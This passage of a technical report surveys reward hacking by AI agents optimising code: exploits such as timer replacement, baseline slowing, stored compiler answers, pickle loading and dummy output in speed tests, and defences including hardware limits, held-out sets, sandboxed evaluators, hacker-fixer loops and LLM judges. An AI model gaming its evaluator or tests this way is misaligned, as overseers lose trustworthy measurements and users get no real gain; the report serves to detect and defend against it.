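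The results suggest that this design keeps most of the possible gain, and sometimes adds to it. One task was to decide when a computing job should use cheap cloud machines that may become unavailable at any moment. Vulcan's rule saved 1.7 times as much as the rule from an unrestricted search with the same number of iterations. In a version with several cloud regions, it saved about 7% less.

Dwivedula and colleagues evolved a separate cache rule for each of 32 combinations of traffic, cache size and object size. Vulcan's rule beat all nine existing methods in two cases and was among the best three in 13. These results don't directly measure how much the restrictions reduce performance, because the earlier cache experiments used other recordings, so the comparison on cloud machines is better evidence.

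Connecting Vulcan to the surrounding system took 62 to 104 lines of code per task. This is little work if the same template serves many searches, as it did for the 32 cache rules.

The search for Vulcan's cache rules also left running time out of the score. It maximised the share of requests the cache could answer, and only a time limit on each test discouraged slow rules. The resulting rules took 13.4 times as long to run as FIFO on average, while LRU took about the same time as FIFO. Looking at only five randomly chosen objects before each eviction cut one rule's running time from 15 to 5 times FIFO's, with little effect on its results.

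### Plausibility limits

An evaluator can also look for implausibly large speedups. KernelBench's code flags any speedup above 10x as possible reward hacking that the user should check. Adding such a flag takes almost no work, but the right threshold depends on how much the baseline can be improved.

A hardware limit adapts to the task. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16 on an NVIDIA H100:

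- The calculation needs 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The GPU can do at most 990 trillion per second, so this takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- The GPU has to move about 100 million bytes to and from its main memory. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this takes at least 0.03 milliseconds.

The two can overlap, so the shortest possible time is the larger of the two, 0.138 milliseconds. A shorter measured time means something is wrong with the kernel, the timer or the assumptions.

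The same method would have caught the ReLU shortcut without any hidden inputs. The array has 1.6 billion numbers of 4 bytes each, so a real kernel has to move about 12.9 billion bytes to read and write them all. The H200 in that test moves at most 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so the work takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a 374-fold speedup to be genuine, the baseline would have had to take at least a second.

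Lin and colleagues calculate such limits automatically and inspect any kernel that beats them. Their scoring formula also gives these kernels scores above its intended maximum of 1. For example, with a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a false time of 10 microseconds would score 5.

Beating a hardware limit doesn't prove that a kernel cheats, because the limit is calculated for a particular algorithm and number format. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 28 models convert 30 programs to run on a GPU. Of the accepted solutions, 103 kept the original algorithm and still beat the limit. Among these, 66 did part of the work in narrower number formats on faster units, often with extra steps to recover the lost accuracy. The other 37 performed several steps of a simulation while the data was in fast memory, so they moved less data than the limit assumed.

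A better algorithm can make an even larger difference. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, by a full matrix. The reference does a complete matrix multiplication. A CUDA-L1 kernel only scales each row of the full matrix, which gives the same answer 64 times as fast. Automatically rejecting any speedup above 10 times would have discarded this kernel, so these limits should trigger an inspection instead.

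Raising the limit to allow for such methods makes the check less sensitive. In *Omokage*, the GPU's fastest units have 15 to 30 times the peak speed of its ordinary 32-bit units. Suppose a calculation needs at least 3 milliseconds on the ordinary units and 0.1 on the fastest. A limit based on the ordinary units would catch a false time of 1 millisecond, but a limit based on the fastest units would not.

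Small exploits can avoid triggering any threshold. Suppose the baseline takes 1.4 milliseconds for the matrix multiplication whose hardware limit is 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel takes 1.2 milliseconds but the timer misses 60% of that time, it appears to take 0.48. Its false speedup of 2.9 is below the threshold of 10, and its measured time is well above the hardware limit. Programs that call the reference and run at its normal speed stand out even less.

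Requiring a minimum speedup can filter out some of the weaker exploits. Shetty and Jain (2025) studied GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up existing software projects. On average, 30% of the models' solutions were reward hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. The rate fell as they raised the required speedup, because most of the tricks were crude and didn't speed up the code enough. But a minimum speedup would not have stopped the ReLU shortcut.

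Competitions with public evaluation code need several kinds of checks, since participants can study each one. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues combine hardware limits, fixed rules about the code and a language model that looks for new exploits. When the model finds an exploit with high confidence, they add a fixed rule to detect it, which takes little compute to apply.

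In three live competitions for AMD graphics processors, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after KernelGuard was introduced. The comparison between the two periods was not a controlled experiment, so other changes among the participants may have contributed to the fall. The later figure would also exclude any new exploit that neither the rules nor the model detected.

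## Gains that disappear outside the evaluator's test cases

A candidate can pass every validity check, be timed correctly and still be no better than the baseline in ordinary use. It may have measured well by chance, it may be better only on the instances the evaluator scored, or the benchmark task may differ from the program's real work. Extra timing runs fix only the first of these problems.

### Choosing the luckiest measurement

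In the earlier example of 100 equally fast candidates, a random timing error of 2% gave the best one a false gain of about 5%. A larger pool makes the false gain larger. The largest of 200 normally distributed errors is on average 2.75 standard deviations above zero, so the best of 200 such candidates appears

2.75 × 2% = 5.5%

faster than the baseline. With 1,000 candidates, the false gain would be 6.5%.

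Replacing the winner's old timing with the average of sixteen new ones removes the false gain and leaves an error of 2% / √16 = 0.5%. Averaging the old timing with a single new one would still leave a false gain of about 2.75%.

Re-timing several finalists and choosing again brings back part of the problem. If the evaluator times the best ten candidates once more and picks the fastest, that candidate will appear about 3.1% faster than it really is. The published figure therefore has to come from runs made after the final choice.

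Noise also makes the search miss good candidates. Suppose the true speeds of the 200 candidates vary with a standard deviation of 1%. The candidate with the best measured time then appears about 6.1% faster than average, but only a fifth of that gain, 1.2%, is real. The truly fastest candidate is about 2.7% faster than average. Timing every candidate 16 times would raise the selected candidate's real gain to about 2.5%, and re-timing only the top 20 would achieve part of that improvement with much less compute.

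Identifying lucky scores requires new measurements, because no calculation on the old scores can do it. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of an agent that optimises programs. One rewrite added a penalty meant to guard against lucky scores, based on each candidate's distance from the median of the top candidates. The penalty left the candidates in the same order, so it never changed which one the agent chose. The researchers also warn that a falsely accepted rewrite becomes the version that later steps edit, so a single noisy comparison can derail the search.

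Some timing errors affect every run in a session, so repeating runs within that session doesn't remove them. In *Metal-Sci*, Gallego (2026) had three language models speed up ten scientific computing kernels on an Apple M1 Pro chip. Between sessions, a kernel's speed as a share of the hardware limit could shift by tens of percentage points, depending on the chip's temperature and what was in its cache. Gallego therefore timed the starting kernels and the winning versions again in one new session and compared only those timings.

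### Kernels that fit the scored sizes

Gallego's evaluator scores each kernel on three problem sizes. It uses a fourth size, hidden from the model, only once, after the search ends. The table shows some of the speedups over the starting kernel.

| Kernel | Model | Scored sizes | Speedup | Held-out size | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 32³, 64³, 128³ | 2.95 | 256³ | 0.23 |
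| 3D Fourier transform | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32³, 64³, 128³ | 1.19 | 256³ | 1.20 |
| Random sampling | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8, 16, 32 dimensions | 10.6 | 24 dimensions | Wrong result |
| Random sampling | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8, 16, 32 dimensions | 10.7 | 24 dimensions | 17.6 |
| Plasma equilibrium | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65², 257², 513² | 2.89 | 129² | 2.91 |

GPT-5.5's Fourier transform was correct at the held-out size but more than four times slower than the kernel it replaced. Opus's sampling kernel failed at its held-out size, so that test also served as a validity check, much like the hidden inputs in KernelBench-Verified.

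Across all tasks and models, 21 kernels gained at least 5% on the scored sizes, and 14 of them also gained at least 5% on the held-out size. The other seven did not, though noise may explain some of these cases. In nine further cases, the search improved the score by 3% or less, yet the winning kernel ran at 0.82 to 1.12 times the starting kernel's speed on the held-out size. A 10% loss at one size is therefore weak evidence of a real slowdown. The drop in the Fourier transform's speed is far too large for noise to explain.

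Of the ten tasks, only the Fourier transform has a held-out size outside the range of scored sizes. The other nine test whether a kernel works between the sizes it was selected for, which is usually easier than working beyond them. If users will run larger problems than the evaluator can practically score, at least one held-out case should also be larger than the scored sizes.

### The SimpleTES quantum router

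Fitting can also affect a heuristic that has to work on many different programs. In *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a search system called SimpleTES to evolve rules for qubit routing, and report 24.5% less gate overhead. The model wrote the rules that choose the starting layout and score the possible SWAPs. In the published code, WILL's *SimpleTES*, the system generates several candidates at each step, keeps the best and continues until it has used up its evaluations. Each candidate receives one combined score.

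The benchmark has 24 circuits, each routed on three devices, for a total of 72 instances. Xu and colleagues, who developed the quspect compiler, ran the best published SimpleTES router on these and on 117 other instances (39 other circuits on the same three devices). They compared it with LightSABRE, the standard router in IBM's Qiskit software, and with their own router. The table gives the change in inserted SWAPs relative to LightSABRE.

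| Device | SimpleTES, 72 instances | SimpleTES, 117 others | quspect's router, 72 instances | quspect's router, 117 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Q20 (20 qubits) | −30.3% | −17.9% | −75.0% | −41.2% |
| Google Willow (105 qubits) | −12.9% | −0.4% | −27.0% | −22.3% |
| IBM Heron (156 qubits) | −8.3% | +4.6% | −12.7% | −9.7% |
| All | −14.2% | −1.0% | −30.0% | −19.3% |

The SimpleTES router used 88,062 SWAPs on the 72 instances it was evolved on, while LightSABRE used 102,692. On the other 117 instances, SimpleTES used 9,506 and LightSABRE used 9,602. SimpleTES used fewer SWAPs than LightSABRE on 30 of these 117, the same number on 22 and more on 65. Its total was still slightly lower because it saved more SWAPs on the 30 than it added on the 65.

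Even if a replay showed that all 189 routings produced valid circuits, the evolved router would still be worse than the standard one on most of the new instances.

Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, meaning that the search fitted the rules to its own test instances. They have an interest in this conclusion because they promote a competing router in the same comparison. However, the drop is measured against LightSABRE, which is not theirs, and they ran SimpleTES with its own evaluator.

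A stronger objection is that the two sets contain very different circuits. LightSABRE needs about 1,426 SWAPs per instance on the original set and only 82 on the new one, so the new circuits are much easier to route. A good router may therefore have fewer SWAPs to save on them.

The quspect router gives a rough idea of how much the change of circuits matters. Xu and colleagues did not tune quspect on the 117 instances, but its lead over LightSABRE also shrank, from 30.0% to 19.3%. If SimpleTES's lead had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have been about 9% instead of 1%. On Willow, quspect's lead hardly changed, while SimpleTES's almost vanished. Tuning on the 117 instances therefore seems to explain more of the drop than the change of circuits does. A fairer test would use new circuits as large as the original 24.

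The 24.5% that Ye and colleagues report may refer to the 20-qubit device alone. Jeong, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *EVODUET*, measured 15,186 SWAPs for the released SimpleTES program on that device, 24.3% below Xu and colleagues' figure for LightSABRE. Xu and colleagues measured 13,980 for SimpleTES, perhaps because they used a different time limit. Jeong and colleagues also evolved a router that uses 14,835 SWAPs, 2.31% fewer than they measured for SimpleTES with the same evaluator. That small gain may not carry over to other circuits either.

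### Kernels inside a training run

Even a gain that holds on new instances can matter little if the benchmark measures only one part of a larger job. For example, adding the quspect router to an earlier version of the full compiler reduced two-qubit gates by only 0.4% to 0.8%, because later stages merge many SWAPs into other gates. In the latest version, its effect is about zero.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, reprint their earlier study *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which measures this kind of loss for GPU kernels. The agent sees a public score, and the researchers compare it with a private score from more realistic use. They used two sets of tasks:

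- 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench. The public score is the kernel's speedup when it runs alone, and the private score is the training speed of a complete model that uses it.
- 10 contest problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing. The public score comes from a few test instances and the private score from the full hidden set.

They define the *hacking rate* as the share of optimisations that improve the public score without improving the private one. A kernel counts if its public speedup is above 1.0 and it either has a private speedup of 1.0 or less or fails a private test. The *hacking gap* is the relative improvement in the public score minus the relative improvement in the private score.

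The size of the gap doesn't determine whether a kernel counts as a hack. A kernel that runs 2.0 times as fast alone and makes training 1.05 times as fast has a gap of 1.00 − 0.05 = 0.95, but it isn't counted as a hack. A kernel with speedups of 1.02 alone and 0.99 in training is counted as one, though its gap is 0.03.

Each agent had 100 steps per task, and the researchers ran every combination three times. Without any countermeasure, the results were:

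| Model | Kernels: rate | Kernels: gap | ALE-Bench: rate | ALE-Bench: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 | 43.3% | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 | 55.7% | 1.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 | 33.3% | 0.83 |

Across all experiments, including those with countermeasures, the rate was 73.8% for kernels and 46.8% for ALE-Bench. Longer searches did worse. On kernels, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

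These rates include harmless failures. If a search finds nothing better than the baseline and keeps its luckiest timing, the public score will almost certainly show a gain. The private score will show no gain about half the time, which gives a hacking rate of about 50%. Small real gains can also count as hacks. If a kernel takes 1% of training time, doubling its speed makes training 0.5% faster, and a measurement with a 2% error would show no gain 40% of the time. Requiring a minimum gain larger than the measurement error would remove most of these cases from the count.

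Zhao and colleagues also tested "retrospection", in which the model reviews its past edits and scores and judges whether it has been exploiting the benchmark. A warning is then added to later prompts. The review took place either after a fixed share of steps, chosen at random, or after each new best score.

| When the model reviews its work | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
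| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

A review helped after 15% of steps but not after 10% or 20%. There is no obvious reason for this, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Reviewing each new best score gave the lowest rate on kernels and the highest on ALE-Bench. Reflection gives the agent no new information about the private instances, which may be why it didn't reliably help there.

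In September 2026, Srikanth and colleagues used a similar transfer test on the agents from their self-rewriting system. Each agent optimised kernels for speed in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into training loops for GPT-2 (a language model), ViT (an image model) and a CNN (an older type of image model). On 38 held-out pairs of a kernel and a training loop, the hacking rate was 55% for the initial agent, 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the version from step 85. An agent the company's engineers had developed over two years also had a rate of 39%.

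The loop never used kernel tasks to choose between agents, so it didn't select for this improvement directly. One plausible cause is a line that the final agent adds to every code-writing prompt, reminding the model that a private test will score its work. Srikanth and colleagues did not test which change was responsible. With 38 pairs, the rates correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 hacks. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the final agent produced only about three fewer hacks than the human-built one.

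### Features that work only separately

SpecBench applies the same idea to whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. SpecBench defines the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program.

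One agent wrote a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The database handled joining and grouping tables separately, so a query that used both failed. Another agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

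Adding combined features to the visible tests cut the gap for the database task from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points for the C compiler. More tests help when the agent is able to do the work but had no reason to, not when the work is too hard for it.

### Whether overfitting is reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues count any public gain without a private gain as reward hacking, and say that on ALE-Bench this means overfitting to the public instances. Xu and colleagues describe the same kind of failure in the SimpleTES router as overfitting and never call it hacking. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld stay closer to the everyday sense of "hacking" by contrasting genuinely solving a task with exploiting weaknesses in how it is tested.

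The choice of definition changes which cases count:

| Case | Public gain without private gain | Exploits a flaw in the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky timing | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.5's Fourier transform | Yes | No |
| The SimpleTES router on Heron | Yes | No |
| The SimpleTES router on all devices | No, because a 1.0% gain remains | No |
| The compiler that stored its answers | Yes | Yes |
| VULCAN's cache rules that understated their memory | No, because a real gain remained | Yes |

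The last row shows that a comparison of public and private gains can miss real exploits as well as count innocent failures.

The same work can therefore have very different hacking rates under different definitions. Suppose that out of 100 optimisations, 45 bring real gains, 20 have lucky timings, 25 fit only the scored sizes and 10 fool the timer. The hacking rate is 55% by Zhao and colleagues' definition and 10% by the narrow one. Zhao and colleagues don't give a rate by the narrow definition, but their manual review in SpecBench found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common. Because the definitions differ, the 73.8% for kernels is also not comparable with SOL-ExecBench's 14.5%, which is the share of submissions in which the evaluator detected a specific exploit.

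The wide definition is useful in practice because a program that works only on the benchmark doesn't help users, whatever the reason. It also fits the definition of reward hacking used so far, which doesn't require intent. But it can make ordinary engineering gaps sound like misconduct. For example, Zhao and colleagues apply it to a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, without using SpecBench's tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. The difference is almost entirely due to the compiler accepting invalid programs that it should reject. Its developers had tested it only on valid programs.

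Reports are more informative when they give the loss of performance on held-out cases and the number of confirmed exploits separately. Engineers also need to know what caused the loss to choose a remedy, since banning a timing trick won't improve a router that needs more varied training circuits.

### Splitting, rotating and retiring held-out cases

A search needs at least three sets of cases. The generator sees scores from the *search set*. A *selection set* is used to choose among a few finalists, and a *final set* is used to measure the chosen one. Srikanth and colleagues use this structure in their work, where agents see public scores, private scores are used to choose which agent to keep, and four outside benchmarks play no part in the choice. In SpecBench, a selection set would have favoured the real C compiler over the stored answers.

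The final test set has to be separate from the held-out cases used to choose a program, because choosing the best score on those cases creates a false gain, just as choosing the best of many noisy timings does. Suppose 200 routers are equally good overall, but each one's performance varies between circuits with a standard deviation of 20%. On 100 held-out circuits, each router's average has a standard error of 20% / √100 = 2%. If the errors are independent, the best of the 200 will appear 5.5% better than it is, on average. With five finalists the average false gain is 2.3%, and with a single router chosen in advance it is zero.

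Related test cases should either all be used in the search or all be held out. SimpleTES's 72 instances come from 24 circuits, so if one device were held out, the search would still use every circuit. It would be better to hold out whole circuits, or whole families of circuits such as adders. Some held-out cases should also come from the setting where people will use the program, as in the training-loop tests. Accelerate Bench's private verifier partly does this by running programs on larger inputs than the agent was given.

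Rotating the search set makes it harder to overfit. For example, an engineer can replace a quarter of the instances every 50 candidates, then rescore the current best program on the new set so that a new candidate doesn't win only because its instances were easier. The selection set also needs replacing after the engineer has used it to choose between more than a handful of candidates.

A case reserved for final evaluation is no longer an untouched test once its result influences any decision, even if the generator never sees it. Xu and colleagues assembled 55 circuits from 41 recent physics papers to test their compiler. Results from an earlier version on these circuits influenced the last round of development, so they describe the collection as an evaluation set, not an untouched test. Retired cases are still useful in the search set, where they can catch old failures that return.

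Replacement test cases are easy to find if new ones keep appearing. Xu and colleagues finished the tested version of their compiler on November 8, 2026, so circuits from papers published after that date could not have influenced it.

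## Auditing the evaluator and keeping it fixed

Held-out cases can expose a program that overfits its test set, but not a faulty evaluator if the same evaluator scores them. Engineers need to test the evaluator itself, and they can do most of this before the search starts.

### Keeping the evaluator out of the candidate's reach

A candidate that runs in the same process as the evaluator can change how the evaluator works. Python lets code replace functions elsewhere in the process, so a kernel can swap the timer for one that always returns zero. An agent can also change the evaluator through any of its files that the agent can edit. For example, it could raise the tolerance for a softmax kernel in a settings file from 0.001 to 1. Correct softmax outputs are always between 0 and 1, so any numbers in that range would then pass.

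The best protection is to run the candidate in one sandbox, copy its outputs to another and score them there. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automated this for 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which agents do jobs by typing commands. For each task, the system runs a reference solution to see which files it changes. The system then typically copies the working folder, and relevant files changed elsewhere, into a clean sandbox that contains the scoring code.

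They asked Claude Opus 5 to cheat with the help of publicly documented exploits. It succeeded in 95.4% of attempts on the original tasks and in 18.3% after the separation. When Opus could read the scoring code, separation reduced its success rate only from 99.3% to 96.1%. A separate sandbox stops a candidate from changing the checks, but the candidate can still exploit a check that is wrong.

The choice of which files the system copies also matters. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. The system copied the whole project folder, including its tests, so an agent could submit its own tests in place of the real ones. A later repair copied only the file that needed fixing and added tests the agent could not change.

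Sometimes the scoring code and the editable code share a folder or even a file, as in the trapped-ion compilers of Kreppel and colleagues. An engineer can then record a checksum (a short number computed from the contents) for everything outside the editable region and check after the run that it hasn't changed. This misses a file that the candidate changes during the test and then changes back. It is safer to restore everything outside the editable region from a clean copy and score in a new process.

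A candidate's output can contain an exploit. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, AlphaEvolve candidates sometimes returned an unexpected type of object to get a high score, such as a list with its own definition of "length". If the score is the number of points in a list, measuring the length of such an object runs the candidate's code, which can return a million for an empty list. The evaluator should receive the output as plain numbers, build its own list from them and count the points in that list.

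The format of the agent's output file also matters. *BenchShield* (2026), which examined 456 agent runs, describes a recurring flaw in which the evaluator loads the agent's output with Python's pickle format. A pickle file can run code as it loads, so the agent's code can run inside the evaluator. A text file of numbers doesn't have this problem.

### Running programs with known verdicts

Once the evaluator is isolated, an engineer can test it with programs it should accept and programs it should reject. Liu and colleagues did this for two of the 32 tasks in Accelerate Bench. The verifier accepted all four unchanged copies of the original programs and both legal modifications, and it rejected all eight invalid versions.

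One task solves a system of equations for two right-hand sides. Its invalid versions left out the second solution, returned undefined numbers, stopped after one iteration or reused the wrong solution. The other task generates text with a small language model, saves its state and continues in a new process. One of its four invalid versions skipped a generation step. All four passed an older set of tests that covered only the attention component, but failed when the verifier checked the whole application.

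Each invalid program also failed the very check it violated. Engineers should always confirm this, because a bad program that crashes for an unrelated reason is no evidence that the check works.

Liu and colleagues point out that these controls don't estimate how often the verifier accepts invalid programs in general. Even if the eight invalid programs were a random sample, a verifier that misses 31% of invalid programs would catch all eight 5% of the time. The evidence on valid programs is even weaker, because only two of the six valid programs differed from the original. A verifier that rejects half of all legal changes would accept both a quarter of the time.

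Unchanged copies of the programs are useful for checking the timer, since their true speedup is exactly 1. Across all 32 tasks, the verifier measured speedups of 0.923 to 1.017 for these copies. But an optimised program's running time can vary more than the baseline's. In one task, it typically varied by 34% between runs on the same input, compared with 3.5% for the baseline.

An audit needs valid controls as well as the invalid ones that engineers tend to think of first, because an evaluator that rejects every program would classify every invalid control correctly. Valid controls catch checks that are too strict, which can push a search towards trivial changes. In the earlier choice between a trivial change and a rewrite that reaches a speedup of 1.5, the rewrite needed a 67% chance of success to match the trivial change when failures scored 0. If the rewrite is correct 80% of the time but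 the evaluator wrongly rejects 30% of correct rewrites, its chance of passing falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, and training will favour the trivial change.

An evolutionary search keeps only the best programs, so it can recover from random rejections by trying again, but not from an evaluator that rejects a whole technique, such as adding numbers in a different order. The valid controls should therefore include real optimisations of several kinds, preferably some that a human expert wrote.

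### Attacking the evaluator before the search does

Controls test only the mistakes that someone thought of. To find others, an engineer can ask a language model to get a high score without doing the work. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, published in June 2026, reports such an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks similar to Terminal Bench. Three models, given only the task descriptions and an instruction to look for shortcuts, found ways to pass 323 of the tasks (16%) without solving them.

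A language model separated the hacks from honest solutions, and the researchers found no mistakes in the first 49 hackable tasks they checked by hand. Zeng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later revised the number of hackable tasks to 409 out of 1,860, or 22%. Both counts are based on 3,632 recorded hacks, so the increase probably comes from a different way of counting tasks, not from new attacks. Because the models were told to cheat, these figures measure how many tasks have a flaw that a model can find, not how often a model would exploit one unprompted.

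The June paper also automates the repairs, with three agents that take turns:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without solving the task. If all three fail, the loop ends.
2. The fixer reads the successful attack and edits the evaluator to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the loop keeps the edit. Otherwise the loop undoes the edit and shows the failure to the fixer.

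The hacker can read the evaluator's code, which helps a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might find without it. In one KernelBench task, a hacker raised the reported speedup to 93,862 times by slowing the baseline. It found the reference program in memory and made that program do extra work. None of 49 attacks by a model that could not read the code used this idea.

On KernelBench, Gemini 3 Flash both hacked the evaluator and fixed it. The researchers then tested the repaired evaluator with attacks from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that could not read the code. The stronger model's success rate fell from 76% to 0%, or from 62% to 0% when it received descriptions of known exploits. However, an attack counted as a success only if it reached a speedup of at least 12x. A hack with a false 3x speedup would have counted as blocked, though it could easily score highest in a real search.

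In the same experiment, inadequate valid controls led to a final evaluator that rejected every honest kernel. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with the reference solution. The reference never uses PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, which most honest kernels need, so it still passed after the fixer blocked that function. The researchers then had the fixer relax two of the defences, after which 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed. But when they relaxed an earlier version of the evaluator in the same way, the success rate of attacks without hints rose from 0% to 61%. An engineer who loosens a check should therefore repeat the attacks as well as the valid controls.

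Even with a real solver, repairs can reject honest work. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, the loop cut the success rate of attacks without hints from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, the fixer required the program's gradients to match a reference. This blocked a hack but also rejected solutions that added regularisation, a legitimate change to the formula.

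Zeng and colleagues tried to prevent this with three checks on every repair. A model reviewed the edit, the system replayed known honest solutions, and a new solver attempted the task. The table gives their results for Claude Opus 5's attempts at the 102 tasks. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, made all the repairs.

| Evaluator | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks, code hidden | Successful attacks, code visible |
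|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Repair loop without separation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| Separation and a single repair | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Separation and up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| The same without checks on the repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

The single repair was based on up to 15 successful attacks collected in advance, yet its result was weaker, which suggests that attacking again after each repair helps. In the Astropy task, the hacker disabled a library comparison function that the tests used. The fixer wrote its own function, and the hacker overwrote that one too. Later attacks supplied made-up answers for the test cases or ended the tests early.

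Of the three checks on repairs, replaying known solutions had the clearest effect. Without it, the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 87.6%. Removing only the new solver or only the review didn't lower it, although the solver caught at least one bad repair that had passed all 11 replays. An engineer with little time should therefore start by collecting varied honest solutions.

The last column shows the risk of publishing an evaluator. On 53 KernelBench tasks, the repaired evaluators stopped nearly all attacks by models that could not read the evaluator code, but models that could read it still succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts.

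Scanning a new evaluator for known mistakes takes less effort. AlphaEvolve's interface has a critique agent that does this before a search begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that the agent found common flaws effectively, but that new hacks still often emerged during the search.

### Reading the winning programs

Someone should also read the code of the best programs. In an evolutionary search this can be quick, because the best program is usually only a few edits away from the seed program. Large benchmarks produce too many programs for people to read, so some use language models as judges.

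HackDetector, which classed 30% of solutions in GSO as hacks, is one such judge. Shetty and Jain give GPT-5 a file with the relevant tests, a human expert's solution, the model's solution and a short set of criteria. GPT-5 judges the file several times independently, and HackDetector takes the majority verdict.

One flagged solution, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether a list of row numbers was consecutive by looking only at the first, middle and last numbers. When given rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, it therefore returned rows 0 to 4. The tests didn't expose the mistake because they used consecutive, reversed and random lists, but it is obvious from reading the code.

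Shetty and Jain tuned the tool by checking hundreds of flagged hacks by hand, but they give no error rates. Checking flagged solutions can reveal false alarms but not missed hacks. If the tool never raised a false alarm but caught only 60% of hacks, a measured hack rate of 30% would mean a true rate of 50%. Majority voting doesn't help if GPT-5 misclassifies the same code every time.

Two different models are less likely to share a misunderstanding, but they may disagree a lot. In the audit of 453 fast kernels by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14 and GPT-5.5 flagged 40, but they had only six kernels in common. Two of those six were legitimate kernels for a fixed shape. Both models' instructions required code that works on any shape, which is stricter than the benchmark's rule.

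Requiring both judges to agree also excluded real errors, because only Claude flagged the eight kernels with incorrect algebra. Most of the 34 kernels that only GPT-5.5 flagged differ from the reference in rare cases, such as undefined numbers. If the eight algebra errors and the other four of the six kernels flagged by both judges are all genuine, the judges agreed on only four of at least 12 wrong kernels.

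When agents work for hours, a judge may have to search the record of everything they did to find a hack. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a test of this ability from Meta. It has 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research, 41 with natural hacks and 128 with hacks that a model inserted afterwards. A typical record has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack, and the judge has to identify the hacking commands by number. In one example, an agent raised the measured speed of a language model from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second by returning dummy text during the speed test.

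The best judge, Claude Opus 5, had a precision of 69.68%, meaning the share of the commands it named that were really part of a hack. Its recall, the share of hacking commands that it found, was 72.64%. The F1 score combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and Opus averaged 64.88 out of 100. (The formula gives 71 for the two averages, but Li and colleagues calculate F1 for each record and then average the results.) The weakest of the eight judges scored 32.33.

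These figures may overstate how well the judges perform, because a model first screened the records for natural hacks, and the benchmark leaves out any that it missed. Every record contains a hack, so HackBench can't measure how often a judge wrongly flags a run without one. This false-alarm rate matters a great deal when hacks are uncommon. Suppose a judge catches 70% of hacked runs and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 runs contain a hack, it will raise 35 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and miss 15 hacks.

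A language model is therefore more useful for deciding what a person should read first than for rejecting programs automatically. A suspicion about a program is easier to settle if someone finds a permitted input on which the program gives a wrong answer. That input can then become a permanent test.

### Telling the model not to cheat

Forbidding hacking in the prompt seems simpler, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested this on 89 tasks. The agent could find a folder containing the solution and the tests, and software recorded whether the agent opened the files. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened them under each of five versions of the prompt.

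| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "Avoid information leaks" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
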